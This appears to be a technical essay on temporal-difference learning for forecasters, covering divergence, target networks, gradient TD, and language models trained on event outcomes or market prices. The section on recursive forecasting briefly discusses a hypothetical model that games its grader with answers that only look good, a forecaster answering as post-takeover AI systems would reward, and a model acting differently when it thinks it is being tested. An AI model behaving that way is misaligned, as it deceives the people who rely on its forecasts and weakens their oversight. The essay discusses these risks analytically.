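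These percentages include the controller's reaction to the critic's errors, but a forecaster's targets have the same weakness if its later forecasts omit facts that still matter. Like the discount factor, λ applies once per revision, so its right value also depends on how often the program revises its forecast. If the contractor's effect stays hidden for three months, a program that revises monthly needs a λ of at least 0.93 to keep its target within 0.05, and one that revises daily needs about 0.9975.

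## When do the forecasts run away instead of settling?

A forecast that learns from a mistaken later forecast ends up wrong, but it normally stops changing once it matches its target. Leakage, hidden information and discounting all cause errors that settle in this way. Training diverges when each update makes the next one larger, so the forecasts never settle. This can happen even when some parameter values would make every forecast exactly right.

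### Two forecasts that share one parameter

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain divergence with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A chain has two situations, and the estimates in them are θ and 2θ, so a single parameter sets both. Suppose a program uses this rule to forecast how many days late a bridge will open: θ days at the first revision and 2θ at the second. Every bridge in fact opens on time, so θ = 0 makes both forecasts correct.

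Suppose θ starts at 10 and the program trains only on the first link, with γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The first forecast is 10 and its target, the second forecast, is 20, so the update adds 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1 and θ becomes 11. This also raises the second forecast to 22, so the gap grows from 10 to 11. The next update takes θ to 12.1. After 50 updates, the first forecast is 1,174 days.

A table with a separate entry for each forecast would raise the first from 10 to 20 and stop. The stop-gradient doesn't prevent runaway growth here, because the target still changes whenever θ does. Discounting prevents it only if γ is one half or less, because each update changes θ by α(2γ − 1)θ.

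### When many questions are still open

A program that trains on live questions can produce this imbalance without anyone intending it. Suppose every chain in the records contains both forecasts, but only a share ρ of the questions have resolved. Every chain trains the first link, which changes θ by αθ. The resolved chains also train the last link, where the forecast is 2θ and the outcome is 0. The gradient there is 2, so the change is α(0 − 2θ) × 2 = −4αθ. The expected change per chain is

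αθ(1 − 4ρ)

If fewer than a quarter of the questions have resolved, θ moves away from the correct value. The table starts from θ = 10 and applies this average change 50 times with a step size of 0.1.

| Share resolved | θ multiplied each time by | θ after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1,174 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 184 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 27 |
| 25% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.70 | practically 0 |

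In reinforcement learning, data is usually off-policy because the program that generated it acts differently from the one whose values are being learned. Here there are no actions, and the data is off-policy because the records too rarely include the last step, from the second forecast to an outcome, which every real chain takes.

The one-quarter threshold comes from one invented rule, so it is not a general safety limit. If the second forecast is k times the first, the share of questions that must have resolved to prevent divergence is (k − 1)/k², which is highest, at a quarter, when k = 2 and zero when k = 1. Longer chains can require a higher share. With 120 forecasts that each exceed the previous one by 2%, the last is about ten times the first, and training diverges unless about 49% of the questions have resolved.

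Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold only from 1/4 to 1/6, because the targets in an open chain still contain no outcome.

The simplest fix is to leave open questions out of training, but this loses the early learning that bootstrapping was meant to provide. A developer could instead keep them and weight each recorded last link by 1/ρ. This restores the average update of a complete data set, but if 10% of questions have resolved, each outcome and its noise count ten times. Both fixes also require the resolved questions to resemble the open ones. The demolition records described earlier don't meet this requirement, because every question that resolves early resolves yes.

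### Probabilities run to certainty

A probability cannot reach 1,174. Suppose the program forecasts the chance that a bridge opens late, as σ(θ) at the first revision and σ(2θ) at the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. With log loss, a standard loss for probabilities, training on the first link alone gives

θ ← θ + α[σ(2θ) − σ(θ)]

If θ starts at 0.4, the forecasts are 0.60 and 0.69. The second is always closer to certainty, so training the first toward it raises both. With a step size of 0.1, the first forecast reaches 0.90 after about 145 updates and 0.99 after about 1,100. If θ starts at −0.4, the forecasts are 0.40 and 0.31, and both fall toward 0. In each case the forecasts approach certainty in the direction they first leaned, and as the gap between them shrinks toward zero, so does the training loss.

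A few outcomes can stop the forecasts from running away without correcting them. Suppose 5% of the questions have resolved, all as no. From a start of 0.60, the forecasts now rise to 0.885 and 0.983 and stay there, because the pull of the outcomes then balances the pull of the second forecast. So the mechanism that makes an unbounded estimate diverge can hold a probability at a stable but wrong value. Once more than about 8.6% of the questions have resolved, both forecasts fall toward the correct value of 0 from any start.

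Squared error can also let forecasts run away. Its gradient almost vanishes when a forecast is close to 0 or 1, so an outcome barely corrects a forecast that is confidently wrong. In this example, forecasts that start high enough then rise to certainty whenever fewer than half the questions have resolved.

### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". All three contribute to the runaway forecasts in the bridge example. Without shared parameters, changing the forecast would not move its target. Training only on outcomes would remove the moving target. And if the program trained on the last link as often as real chains pass through it, the outcomes would pull θ down faster than the first link pushed it up.

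A short calculation shows why on-policy data make linear TD learning settle in chains that end. Suppose there is a setting of the parameters at which the average update is zero. Let d(t) be the difference between the current forecast at step t and the forecast at that setting. After the last forecast comes the real outcome, which is the same in both cases, so d is 0 there. With small steps, the average update changes the squared distance between the parameters and that setting by −α times the average of

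d(0)² + [d(1) − d(0)]² + … + [0 − d(H − 1)]²

Every term is a square, so the distance shrinks. In the bridge example the differences are θ, 2θ and 0, and the sum is θ² + θ² + 4θ² = 6θ².

An open chain lacks the final step back to 0, so the same algebra replaces the last square with −d², where d corresponds to the latest forecast. Only this term can push the parameters away. If at least half the chains have resolved and the open ones are otherwise similar, the negative terms can't outweigh the positive ones, so linear forecasts don't run away, whatever their features.

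The proof described earlier for endless discounted chains also requires on-policy data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that even a small departure from that condition can make the forecasts run away. In its version of the two-situation example, the second situation leads back to itself forever and γ is 0.99. With 99% of the training on the first situation, the average update is about 0.97αθ, which moves θ away from zero. Giving the first situation more than about 4% of the training is enough to make θ grow, because the second situation's target is 0.99 times its own forecast, so training on it shrinks θ only slightly.

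### Baird's star and a spiral

Baird published the best-known example of divergence in 1995. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, five outer situations all lead to one inner situation, and training visits all six equally often, although the real process would spend nearly all its time in the inner one. The estimates are linear, and their weights grow without bound under repeated updates.

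The features explain why. All rewards are zero, so the correct value is zero everywhere. Each outer estimate is w₀ + 2wᵢ, where wᵢ is that situation's own weight, and the inner estimate is 2w₀ + w₆. The shared weight w₀ counts twice in the inner situation, like θ in the bridge example. Suppose the inner estimate exceeds the outer ones by a gap D, and γ is 1. One small update in each of the six situations raises the outer estimates by 9αD and the inner estimate by 10αD. The gap grows by αD, so the next round of updates is larger.

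The survey contrasts this with TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, which also combined bootstrapping with function approximation but learned on-policy, from games it played against itself, and succeeded. The survey concludes that any two parts of the triad are safe together.

On-policy data keep linear forecasts from diverging, but not all nonlinear ones. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a chain of three situations in which TD learning diverges even with on-policy data. From each situation, the chain either stays or moves to the next with equal probability. All rewards are zero, so the correct estimates are zero too. A single parameter sets the three estimates, and as it increases, they spiral slowly outward from zero. The average next estimates always lie further round in the direction the spiral turns. The update can only move the estimates along the spiral, so it follows that direction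 and moves them further from zero with each turn.

This curve rules out a general proof that on-policy data make a neural network's forecasts settle, though nobody would choose it for a real forecaster.

### How often it happened in Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen, has all three parts of the triad: a neural network, bootstrapped targets, and training on stored moves from earlier versions of itself. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DQN succeeded because its designers made training stable enough in practice, although they had not eliminated the instability.

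van Hasselt and colleagues measured how much instability remained. They varied the type of target, the number of steps before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and how strongly training favoured stored moves with large TD errors. This gave 336 settings, which they ran three times on each of 57 games. They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any larger estimate "soft divergence".

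No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common. Estimates often rose above a million before falling back below 100. The researchers reproduced this pattern in the two-situation example by adding a second trainable parameter, u, which changed the estimates from wφ to w(φ + u), where φ is 1 or 2. The estimates rose sharply, then converged to zero.

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, which uses the highest estimated value in the next situation as its target. It occurred in 33% of runs with a version that corrected the resulting overestimation but still took its target values from the network being trained. With double Q-learning, which makes the same correction but takes those values from a slowly changing copy of the network, it occurred in about 10%. A program that only forecasts events never picks the highest of several estimates, so the 61% figure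 overstates its risk.

The other changes had these effects:

| Change | Method | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 1-step to 10-step targets | Q-learning | 94% → 21% |
| From the smallest to the largest networks | Q-learning | 53% → 67% |
| From uniform sampling to strong preference for large errors | Q-learning | 52% → 77% |
| From uniform sampling to strong preference for large errors | Double Q-learning | 2% → 23% |

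With Q-learning, larger networks diverged more than smaller ones, though they also played better. The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. Training more often on moves with large errors raised the rate of divergence even with double Q-learning, probably because it makes the data more off-policy. A developer who trains a forecaster mostly on its largest errors takes the same risk.

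Agents usually played worse in runs with soft divergence, but some still played fairly well with estimates of around 1,000 because they kept the actions in roughly the right order. A correct order isn't enough for a forecaster, whose numbers have to be right. Forecasts also have no equivalent of the limit of 100, above which an estimate must be wrong. A forecast of 0.98 is always possible, so only outcomes can show that it is wrong.

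### Target networks

A target network is a separate copy of the parameters, θ⁻, that supplies the targets. Training holds θ⁻ fixed while it moves θ toward the copy's forecasts for a number of updates, then copies θ into θ⁻ and repeats. Many programs instead move θ⁻ a small fraction of the way toward θ after every update.

In the bridge example, with no outcomes, the copy holds the target at 20 while θ climbs from 10 toward 20. Then the program refreshes the copy and the target jumps to 40. If it refreshes every ten updates, θ grows by a factor of 1.65 over those updates, compared with 2.59 without a target network. van Hasselt and colleagues also noted that the delay between copies slows the divergence in this example but doesn't prevent it.

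Adding outcomes doesn't change this conclusion. If θ trains to completion before each refresh, it reaches

θ = 2θ⁻/(1 + 4ρ)

which is smaller than θ⁻ only if ρ is above a quarter. The threshold is the same as before. Kang proves the underlying point more generally. Training to completion against a frozen copy is the same as fitting a series of regressions, each to the previous one's forecasts. If the series settles, it does so where ordinary TD learning would have settled, and with off-policy data it may not settle.

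With more than one parameter, the copy can determine whether training settles or diverges. Lee (2026) proves in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* that if the series of regressions shrinks every error, training also shrinks every error when the copy is refreshed rarely enough or moves slowly enough. The estimates then converge with no leftover bias. Frequent refreshing depends on a different condition, and either condition can hold without the other. Intermediate periods have no general guarantee. A developer would have to check the condition for each problem, and the theorem covers only linear estimates.

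Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, 2021) obtained convergence under milder conditions by changing the algorithm. They penalised the size of the main parameters and capped the size of both the target network's copy of those parameters and the values that copy moves toward at each update. If the penalty is strong enough relative to the features, linear estimates converge even on off-policy data.

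The penalty biases the forecasts, and the bias grows as fewer outcomes are available. Suppose a program gives the same forecast θ at both revisions and every question eventually resolves as yes. The first link has no effect because the two forecasts are already equal. The last link pulls θ toward 1 with strength ρ, the fraction of questions that have resolved, and the penalty pulls it toward 0 with strength η, so training settles at ρ/(ρ + η). With η = 0.1, the forecast is 0.91 when every question has resolved but only 0.50 when a tenth have.

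Without a penalty, off-policy TD learning can have an arbitrarily large error at the point where its updates balance, even when some setting of the parameters comes close to the truth. Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample by Kolter that shows this, and they add a penalty that puts an upper limit on the error.

Every target network also delays learning, as in the combination-lock calculation.

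### Gradient TD

Gradient TD avoids divergence by following the gradient of a real objective, so the update accounts for how the later forecast will move. It gets around the double-sampling problem, described earlier, with a second set of parameters, which learns an estimate h(s) of the average TD error in situation s. The main update is then

w ← w + α·h(s)·[∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]

In the bridge example with no outcomes, the gap is 10. Once h reaches that value, the update changes θ by 0.1 × 10 × (1 − 2) = −1, from 10 to 9. The 2 accounts for the later forecast, which rises twice as fast as the earlier one when θ rises, so raising θ would widen the gap. Because h is an average, ordinary revisions after good or bad news cancel out instead of counting as errors.

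The forecasts now settle at 0, which happens to be correct. They would also settle at 0 if every bridge opened 30 days late, because training without outcomes can only make the two forecasts agree.

Liu, Chen and Zhang proved in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2025) that a linear version with lambda-returns converges on off-policy data without added penalties or limits. The theory is less complete for neural networks. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues extended three variants to lambda-returns and neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025). The plain version should converge to a local optimum. The other two add a correction to the ordinary TD update and have no convergence proof yet. One of them, which also keeps h small, performed best.

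Elelimy and colleagues replaced PPO's usual critic with that variant and compared the result with standard PPO on four simulated robots, with 30 runs each. The new version did clearly better on two and about the same on the others. They had tuned its settings across these tasks but used common default settings for PPO, which may account for some of the lead. In a second comparison, where programs learned from each step as it arrived without storing anything, their method beat two alternatives on all five small video games.

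One drawback is the second network, though Elelimy and colleagues measured no loss of speed from it in their PPO version. A less obvious drawback is that the main forecasts can learn only as well as h does. Earlier gradient methods had a reputation for learning slowly.

### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD weights the ordinary update by an emphasis, which reflects how much other estimates depend on the one being updated. In the simplest form, the first situation in a chain has an emphasis of 1. For each later situation, the program multiplies the previous emphasis by γ and by a ratio that corrects for steps the data contain too often or too rarely, then adds 1. It multiplies each update by the emphasis and by the ratio for the step it is learning from.

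In Kang's example, this raises the total weight of the second situation from 0.01 to about 99, while the weight of the first stays at 0.99. The average update changes from 0.97αθ, which moves θ away from zero, to about −2.99αθ, which moves θ toward zero.

In the bridge example, the two forecasts have emphases of 1 and 2. If the program applies no ratio for the missing outcomes, the expected change becomes αθ(1 − 8ρ), so training still diverges when fewer than an eighth of the questions have resolved. With a ratio of 1/ρ on the last link, training always settles, but that ratio would have been enough without the emphasis. Emphasis is useful when the data start from the wrong situations, as in Kang's example, because correcting single steps isn't enough there.

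Liu and colleagues report that emphatic TD has better guarantees on its final error than gradient TD but usually has larger variance. The ratios multiply along the chain, and the variance of the emphasis can grow without limit. Even when every ratio is 1, the emphasis adds up along a chain with γ = 1, so the last of 120 forecasts gets 120 times the weight of the first.

### A separate forecaster for each horizon

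De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, remove the loop altogether. Their method learns a separate function Vʰ for each horizon h, which predicts the total reward over the next h steps. Each function takes its target from the one below:

Vʰ(s) ← Vʰ(s) + α[r + γVʰ⁻¹(s′) − Vʰ(s)]

V⁰ is always zero, because no reward can arrive in zero steps. V¹ therefore trains only on real rewards. Once V¹ has settled, V² has stable targets, and the same holds for each later function once the one before it has settled. No function trains toward its own estimates, so updating it cannot move its targets. For linear estimates, each level is an ordinary regression that stays stable however the data were sampled.

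In the bridge example, the first forecast would have its own parameter. With no outcomes, it would rise from 10 to 20 and stop, as it would in a table. The method replaces divergence with a stable error that outcomes can then correct.

It also makes better use of questions that take decades to resolve. A program can forecast whether a bridge will be demolished within h years, instead of whether it will be demolished before 2066. The one-year version resolves every year, as yes for a few bridges and no for the rest, so the noes are no longer missing. The program trains its two-year forecast on next year's one-year forecast, and a 40-year forecast needs 40 such levels. Maystre and Russo's rule for patient survival has the same structure. The records must still include bridges of every age up to 40, but no single bridge has to stay in them for 40 years.

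This approach needs a separate set of estimates for each horizon. De Asis and colleagues reduce the computation with multi-step targets, so that each level learns from the one n steps below. Each time step then takes n − 1 + H/n operations. For a chain of 120, that is 21 operations when n is 10 or 12, down from 120. Sharing parameters between horizons would reduce it further, but their argument for stability with neural networks assumes that the horizons share no weights. Separate parameters also prevent what the program learns about 119-day forecasts from improving its 120-day forecasts. Errors still add up from level to level, just as they do along an ordinary chain.

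### Normalisation instead of a target network

Researchers have more recently tried to keep a single network stable by controlling the size of its internal features. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activity to a standard size for every input. In the bridge example, the forecasts ran away because a feature was twice as large in the second situation as in the first. If the two feature vectors have equal length, training on the link between the situations can't widen the gap between their forecasts, because a change in the parameters moves the first forecast at least as much as the second.

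This argument covers one link and fixed features, whereas a real network has many links and learns its features as it trains. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) gives a broader analysis of layer normalisation combined with a penalty on the parameters, and uses it to build PQN, a method with no target network and no large store of past moves. PQN ran about 50 times as fast on Atari as a traditional DQN set-up, mostly because it plays many games in parallel on the same chip that trains the network.

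*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains that PQN, besides adding normalisation, replaces DQN's one-step targets with lambda-returns and trains on fresh games instead of stored ones. These two changes weaken the bootstrapping and make the data closer to on-policy, so we can't credit PQN's stability to normalisation alone. A forecaster that learns from old records of open questions would keep the normalisation but lose the fresh data.

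Batch normalisation is risky in TD learning because it can give the same situation different forecasts. In training mode, it rescales each feature using averages over the current group of examples, so a forecast depends on the other examples in the group. In evaluation mode, it uses stored averages instead. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that using evaluation mode at one step of training gave stable learning that beat the version without normalisation, while using training mode at that step made performance much worse.

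*Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) describes work from 2019 in which plain batch normalisation failed because the network and its target copy received different mixtures of actions. Normalising over both mixtures together and removing the target network brought large improvements. Most such successes come from off-policy methods. Results with on-policy training are mixed, and batch normalisation can harm PPO. In a forecaster, a similar mismatch between the averages used for March and April would create a gap between the two forecasts that didn't come from news, and one-step training would then adjust the forecaster to reduce it.

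## What changes when the forecaster is a language model predicting real events?

Before a language model answers, a developer can tell it how its forecasts will be rewarded. The networks in the combination-lock and Atari experiments had no such information, and training only moved their outputs toward their targets. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes using this difference to get better answers to questions that take months to resolve. He argues for the method but reports no experiments.

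Arun imagines an AI model called Requiem in August 2032. Its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters, but its forecast for November's presidential election is polished and unreliable. During training, its developers could check only the forecasts that resolved within about a month, so they rewarded longer-range answers according to a second model's immediate judgement. Requiem therefore learned to give long-range answers that looked good to that model, even where it could have done better.

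The proposal assumes that the model mainly pursues reward over a short period, and gives it a reason to forecast accurately within that period.

### Predicting the next prediction

The developer breaks the three-month forecast into three one-month forecasts.

| Date | What the developer asks the model | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say in September about its October forecast | The September answer |
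| 7 September | What it will forecast in October | The October answer |
| 7 October | Who will win the election | The result on 7 November |

If the later answers are correct, the nested questions have the same best answer as the direct one, by the law of iterated expectations.

This requires a score for which the best forecast is the average of the possible later forecasts. Squared error and the log score both meet this requirement, but the absolute gap between two forecasts does not. For example, if the bridge program's June forecast has a 25% chance of being 0.80 and a 75% chance of being 0.20, the May forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 0.35. The May forecast with the smallest expected absolute gap is 0.20, the more likely value.

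Arun calls the final outcome essential because without it the model could earn full reward for any answers that agreed with each other, such as 0.5 every month. The developer must also keep control of the final reward. If the question is whether AI systems will take over, the model might give whatever answer the systems in charge afterwards would reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover.

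A poor measure of the outcome causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer asks which technique for detecting misaligned AI will work best, and judges the techniques on test models built with known flaws. The forecaster will then favour the technique that does best on the test models, which may not be the one that works on models that are misaligned in practice.

TD learning changes a program's parameters until its forecasts match their targets, and the program doesn't need to know how it is scored. Recursive forecasting is meant to change which answer a capable model chooses to give, so Arun hopes it will work fairly well even before any training. The method therefore depends on the model believing the developer. A model that thinks the exchange is a test with no real reward may go back to answers that merely look good. The method also wouldn't help with a model that tries to please the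 reader instead of earning reward.

### A small bias at every link

Both methods judge a forecast by a later one, so both can pass errors back along the chain. Arun distinguishes biases that enter the chain once from those that enter at every link. A footnote gives an example of the second kind, in which a forecaster chooses its answer p to maximise its expected reward plus a small bonus, c·k·p, where c sets the direction of the bias and k depends on the question. If c·k is positive, the forecaster gains a little by stating a higher number.

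Let q be the next forecast and m its average. Under squared error, the forecaster maximises

−E[(p − q)²] + ckp

At the maximum the slope is zero, so −2(p − m) + ck = 0, and

p = m + ck/2

Each link therefore adds ck/2. Under the log score, the forecaster maximises

m·ln(p) + (1 − m)·ln(1 − p) + ckp

and the same step gives

p − m = ck·p(1 − p)

For a small bonus, this means that each link multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about e^(ck).

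Suppose ck is 0.02, the true probability is 0.10 and no news arrives. Each forecaster in the chain also knows that the later ones have the same bias.

| Links to the outcome | First forecast, squared error | First forecast, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Arun describes the bias as compounding linearly under squared error and exponentially under the log score. With the same bonus, the bias is always smaller under the log score. There, each link multiplies the odds, which adds only about 0.002 at a probability of 0.10 and at most ck/4, or 0.005, at any probability. Under squared error, each link adds 0.01.

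The size of the reward matters as much as the choice of score. If the developer made the squared-error reward ten times larger without changing the bonus, each link would add 0.001, and the first of 30 forecasts would be 0.13.

If the bonus applies only to the last forecast, the bias enters once. The last forecast is 0.11, and the earlier forecasters predict it correctly, so they also forecast 0.11. If every forecaster has the bias but assumes the others don't, the first forecast is also 0.11. The bias therefore compounds only if every forecaster has it and expects the others to have it too.

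The post's main text says that a bias toward optimism compounds when it is common knowledge among the model's copies, while an appendix says that a model that favors predicting an optimistic outcome applies the bias once. These statements are consistent if the compounding bias affects every number the model gives and the other bias affects only the claim about the election.

Bias accumulates in TD training even when forecasters don't anticipate each other's bias, because each label already includes the bias of the later forecast. If each of 30 forecasts settles 0.01 above its target, the first is 0.40, even though the program has no information about its own tendencies.

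### Correcting a forecast with a biased label

Arun replies that training counteracts this kind of bias, because each biased forecast differs from the next one and the reward penalises the difference. A longer chain adds more bias but also has more places where training can correct it.

The label is biased too. In the squared-error example, the 30 forecasts start at 0.40 and 0.39 and fall to 0.11. The first is 0.30 too high but only 0.01 above its label, so training moves it toward 0.39 instead of 0.10.

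If training adjusts each forecast separately with a step size of 0.1, and no new bias enters, half the error in the first forecast is gone after 150 passes, and 0.02 remains after 300. Training every forecast directly on outcomes would reach the same two levels in about 7 and 25 passes.

A language model makes all its forecasts with the same parameters, so removing the tendency at one link may also remove it at the others. This supports Arun's reply, but a long chain provides less extra evidence than we might expect from its length. The 30 gaps in a resolved chain add up to the gap between the first forecast and the outcome, so if news arrives evenly, we learn no more about a constant bias from their average than from that single gap.

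The separate links help when little news arrives in some months, because the gaps in those months show the bias more clearly. They also help while the question is still open, because the developer can already see up to 29 of the 30 gaps. A bias that pushes every forecast above the next one can therefore show up years before the outcome.

A bias that enters once can't be found this way. If every forecast is 0.11, the only gap is between the last forecast and the outcome. Measuring that gap with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 3,600 resolved questions.

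Arun also argues that if a model could foresee a mistake by its later self, the later self would have a reason to avoid it. He adds in a footnote that this requires the later self to be equally able to recognise the mistake. If no copy of the model can recognise it, every copy can repeat it and still earn full reward until the outcome arrives.

### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose investors will lend the bridge's contractor money for night shifts only if the published probability of opening on time is at least 0.50. The probability is 0.80 with the loan and 0.30 without it. Forecasts of 0.80 and 0.30 are then both correct, because publishing 0.80 leads investors to make the loan and publishing 0.30 leads them to refuse it.

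Training on outcomes reinforces whichever of the two forecasts the program already gives. Optimizing the program for a high score also favours 0.80, because the expected squared error there is 0.16 instead of 0.21. In this example, 0.80 is also the better result for the city. If the forecast concerned a bank run, the same incentive could favour announcing that a run is likely.

Arun gives an example in which several AI companies ask a shared forecaster whether their rivals will keep to a cautious schedule. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company then speeds up to avoid falling behind, so the forecast comes true partly because the forecaster made it. Arun points out that this can happen with any forecasting method. Two possible remedies are to ask what would happen in a world without the forecaster and to build models that ignore their own influence. Both have their own problems.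 The risk grows if the model also takes actions between forecasts.

In a chain, a forecast can also be self-fulfilling, because it can influence the next forecast. Suppose the September model reads the August forecast and gives it half the weight in its own forecast. An error in August then produces a gap between the two forecasts that is half the size of the error, so the squared-error penalty is a quarter as large. The bonus of 0.02 that shifted a forecast by 0.01 now shifts it by 0.04.

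To prevent this, a developer can hide the earlier forecasts and show the later model only the evidence. The system *AlphaBet* trains a language model to search for news and forecast from it. Its best version starts afresh on each date, and a version that carried notes from one date to the next scored slightly worse, so hiding earlier forecasts may do little harm to the later ones.

### Language models trained on outcomes

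Several language models have learned to forecast from outcomes alone. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

| Study | Model | Training data | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 questions | 0.247 | 0.179 |
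| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 questions | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| *AlphaBet* | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events on 3,965 dates | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The rows use different test questions, so only changes within a row are meaningful. *AlphaBet*'s scores are higher partly because they add up the squared errors for every possible answer to a question.

All three studies used a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The average takes the place of a critic, so training uses no bootstrapped value estimate.

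*Future-as-Label* trained on forecasts dated between July 2024 and January 2025 and tested on later ones. The scores in the table come from 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The trained model beat a model seven times its size without this training, which scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven answers from the original model gave only 0.239, so reducing random variation can't explain the improvement.

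*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five scores as training rewards. About 28.5% of its test questions resolved as yes, so a program that always answered 0.285 would have had a mean squared error of 0.204. Training with squared error reduced this to 0.1648, and training with the log score reduced it to 0.1653. With real outcomes as labels, the choice between these two scores therefore made almost no difference to accuracy. In the biased chain of 30 links, however, the first forecast was 0.40 with one of these scores and 0.17 with the other.

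*AlphaBet* comes closest to the setting of TD learning because it trains on several forecasts of the same event, about four on average, but it labels all of them with the outcome. Training on several dates per event instead of one lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome and 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

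Outcome labels therefore helped most with the early forecasts, where bootstrapped errors would have passed through the most steps. But training on several dates also gave the model almost four times as many different situations to learn from, which may account for much of the gain. *AlphaBet* didn't try later forecasts as labels, so it can't show which kind of label works better.

### When single outcomes are too noisy

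Levy's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, reached a less favourable conclusion about outcomes. To test the effect of noise, Levy trained three versions of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first earned reward for coming close to the real answer. For the second, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, so that an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. The third earned reward only for using the right format.

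After 512 problems, the first version answered about 75% correctly, the third about 67.5%, and the version with random labels about 65% on average. With this little data, training on noisy outcomes worked about as well as training on labels that carried no information about the answers.

In an earlier experiment, Levy trained models on real questions that had already resolved, and the models ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy attributed this to the noise in single outcomes. According to a note added to the thesis in October 2026, this explanation is open to doubt because the training divided each group's scores by their standard deviation.

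*AlphaBet* proves that this division can change which probability earns the best score. With large groups, training behaves as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. For a yes-or-no question with forecasts clustered around p, the spread is proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't. The odds that training favours are therefore

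true odds × current odds

If the true probability is 0.10 and the forecasts are already close to it, the favoured odds are 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, a probability of about 0.012, so correct forecasts drift toward certainty.

This alone doesn't explain Levy's result, because the formula pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1 and has no effect at 0.5. But it means the experiment was not a clean test of outcome training. *Future-as-Label* and the study of scoring rules both left out the division, used larger models and several thousand questions, and improved on their starting points.

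Outcomes are also plentiful for questions that resolve quickly. *Curating the Future* describes a set of about 52,000 forecasting questions that language models generated from 250,000 news articles. Training on the unfiltered questions made models worse, so quality still matters. The questions in the scoring-rule study resolved within 7 to 90 days, and a developer can collect thousands of such questions from old news. Bootstrapping has a clearer purpose for questions that take decades to resolve, because no such supply of outcomes exists for them.

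### Later forecasts from someone else

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the outcome can train the model on another forecaster's later estimate. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. For example, a February price can be the label for a forecast made the previous December.

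Where no market exists, they suggest training on the model's own later forecast. A February forecast is useful for training a December one only because it can draw on two more months of news. This is TD learning, though they don't call it that. They would also apply it to questions with no clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. Because such questions never produce an outcome to correct the last label, training could make the answers agree without making them right.

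Lee and colleagues did not train a model this way, and the models in *Future-as-Label*, *AlphaBet* and Levy's thesis all learned from external labels. *OracleProto* (2026), a paper on testing forecasters, mentions a system called Echo that trains on unresolved events with "process-based rewards". Such rewards are generally based on how a model reaches its answer, so they are another way to train without waiting for the outcome.

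Training toward an outside forecast keeps the model's errors out of its labels, because training the model doesn't change the outside forecast. Suppose a market is always 0.03 too high, and the model always settles 0.01 above its label. If each forecast trains toward the next week's market price, the model is 0.04 too high whether the outcome is one week away or thirty. If it trained on its own next forecast instead, it would be 0.30 too high after thirty links. For the same reason, the forecasts can't diverge, as they can when the model trains on its own forecasts and too few questions have resolved.

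However, more market prices won't remove the market's own 0.03. Lee and colleagues add that it is hard to beat the market with a model trained only on market prices. The separation also fails if traders start to use the model's forecasts, because the model's errors can then enter the prices it is trained on.

Levy's main experiment used outside forecasts, although from the same date instead of a later one. Levy trained small models on the current prices of the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket, a betting site. The trained models matched those prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, did. This shows that they learned to imitate the market, but not whether they predicted events better.

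### Mixing the outcome with a later price

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, trained GPT-4o to predict whether announced company mergers would go through. The target company's share price implies a probability, because it rises toward the offer price as investors become more confident. For the risk that a deal fails and shareholders get no better offer, the training target is

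α × (failure probability implied by the market seven days later) + (1 − α) × outcome

The weight α is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls smoothly to zero as the deal nears resolution. The seven-day delay gives investors time to absorb the news.

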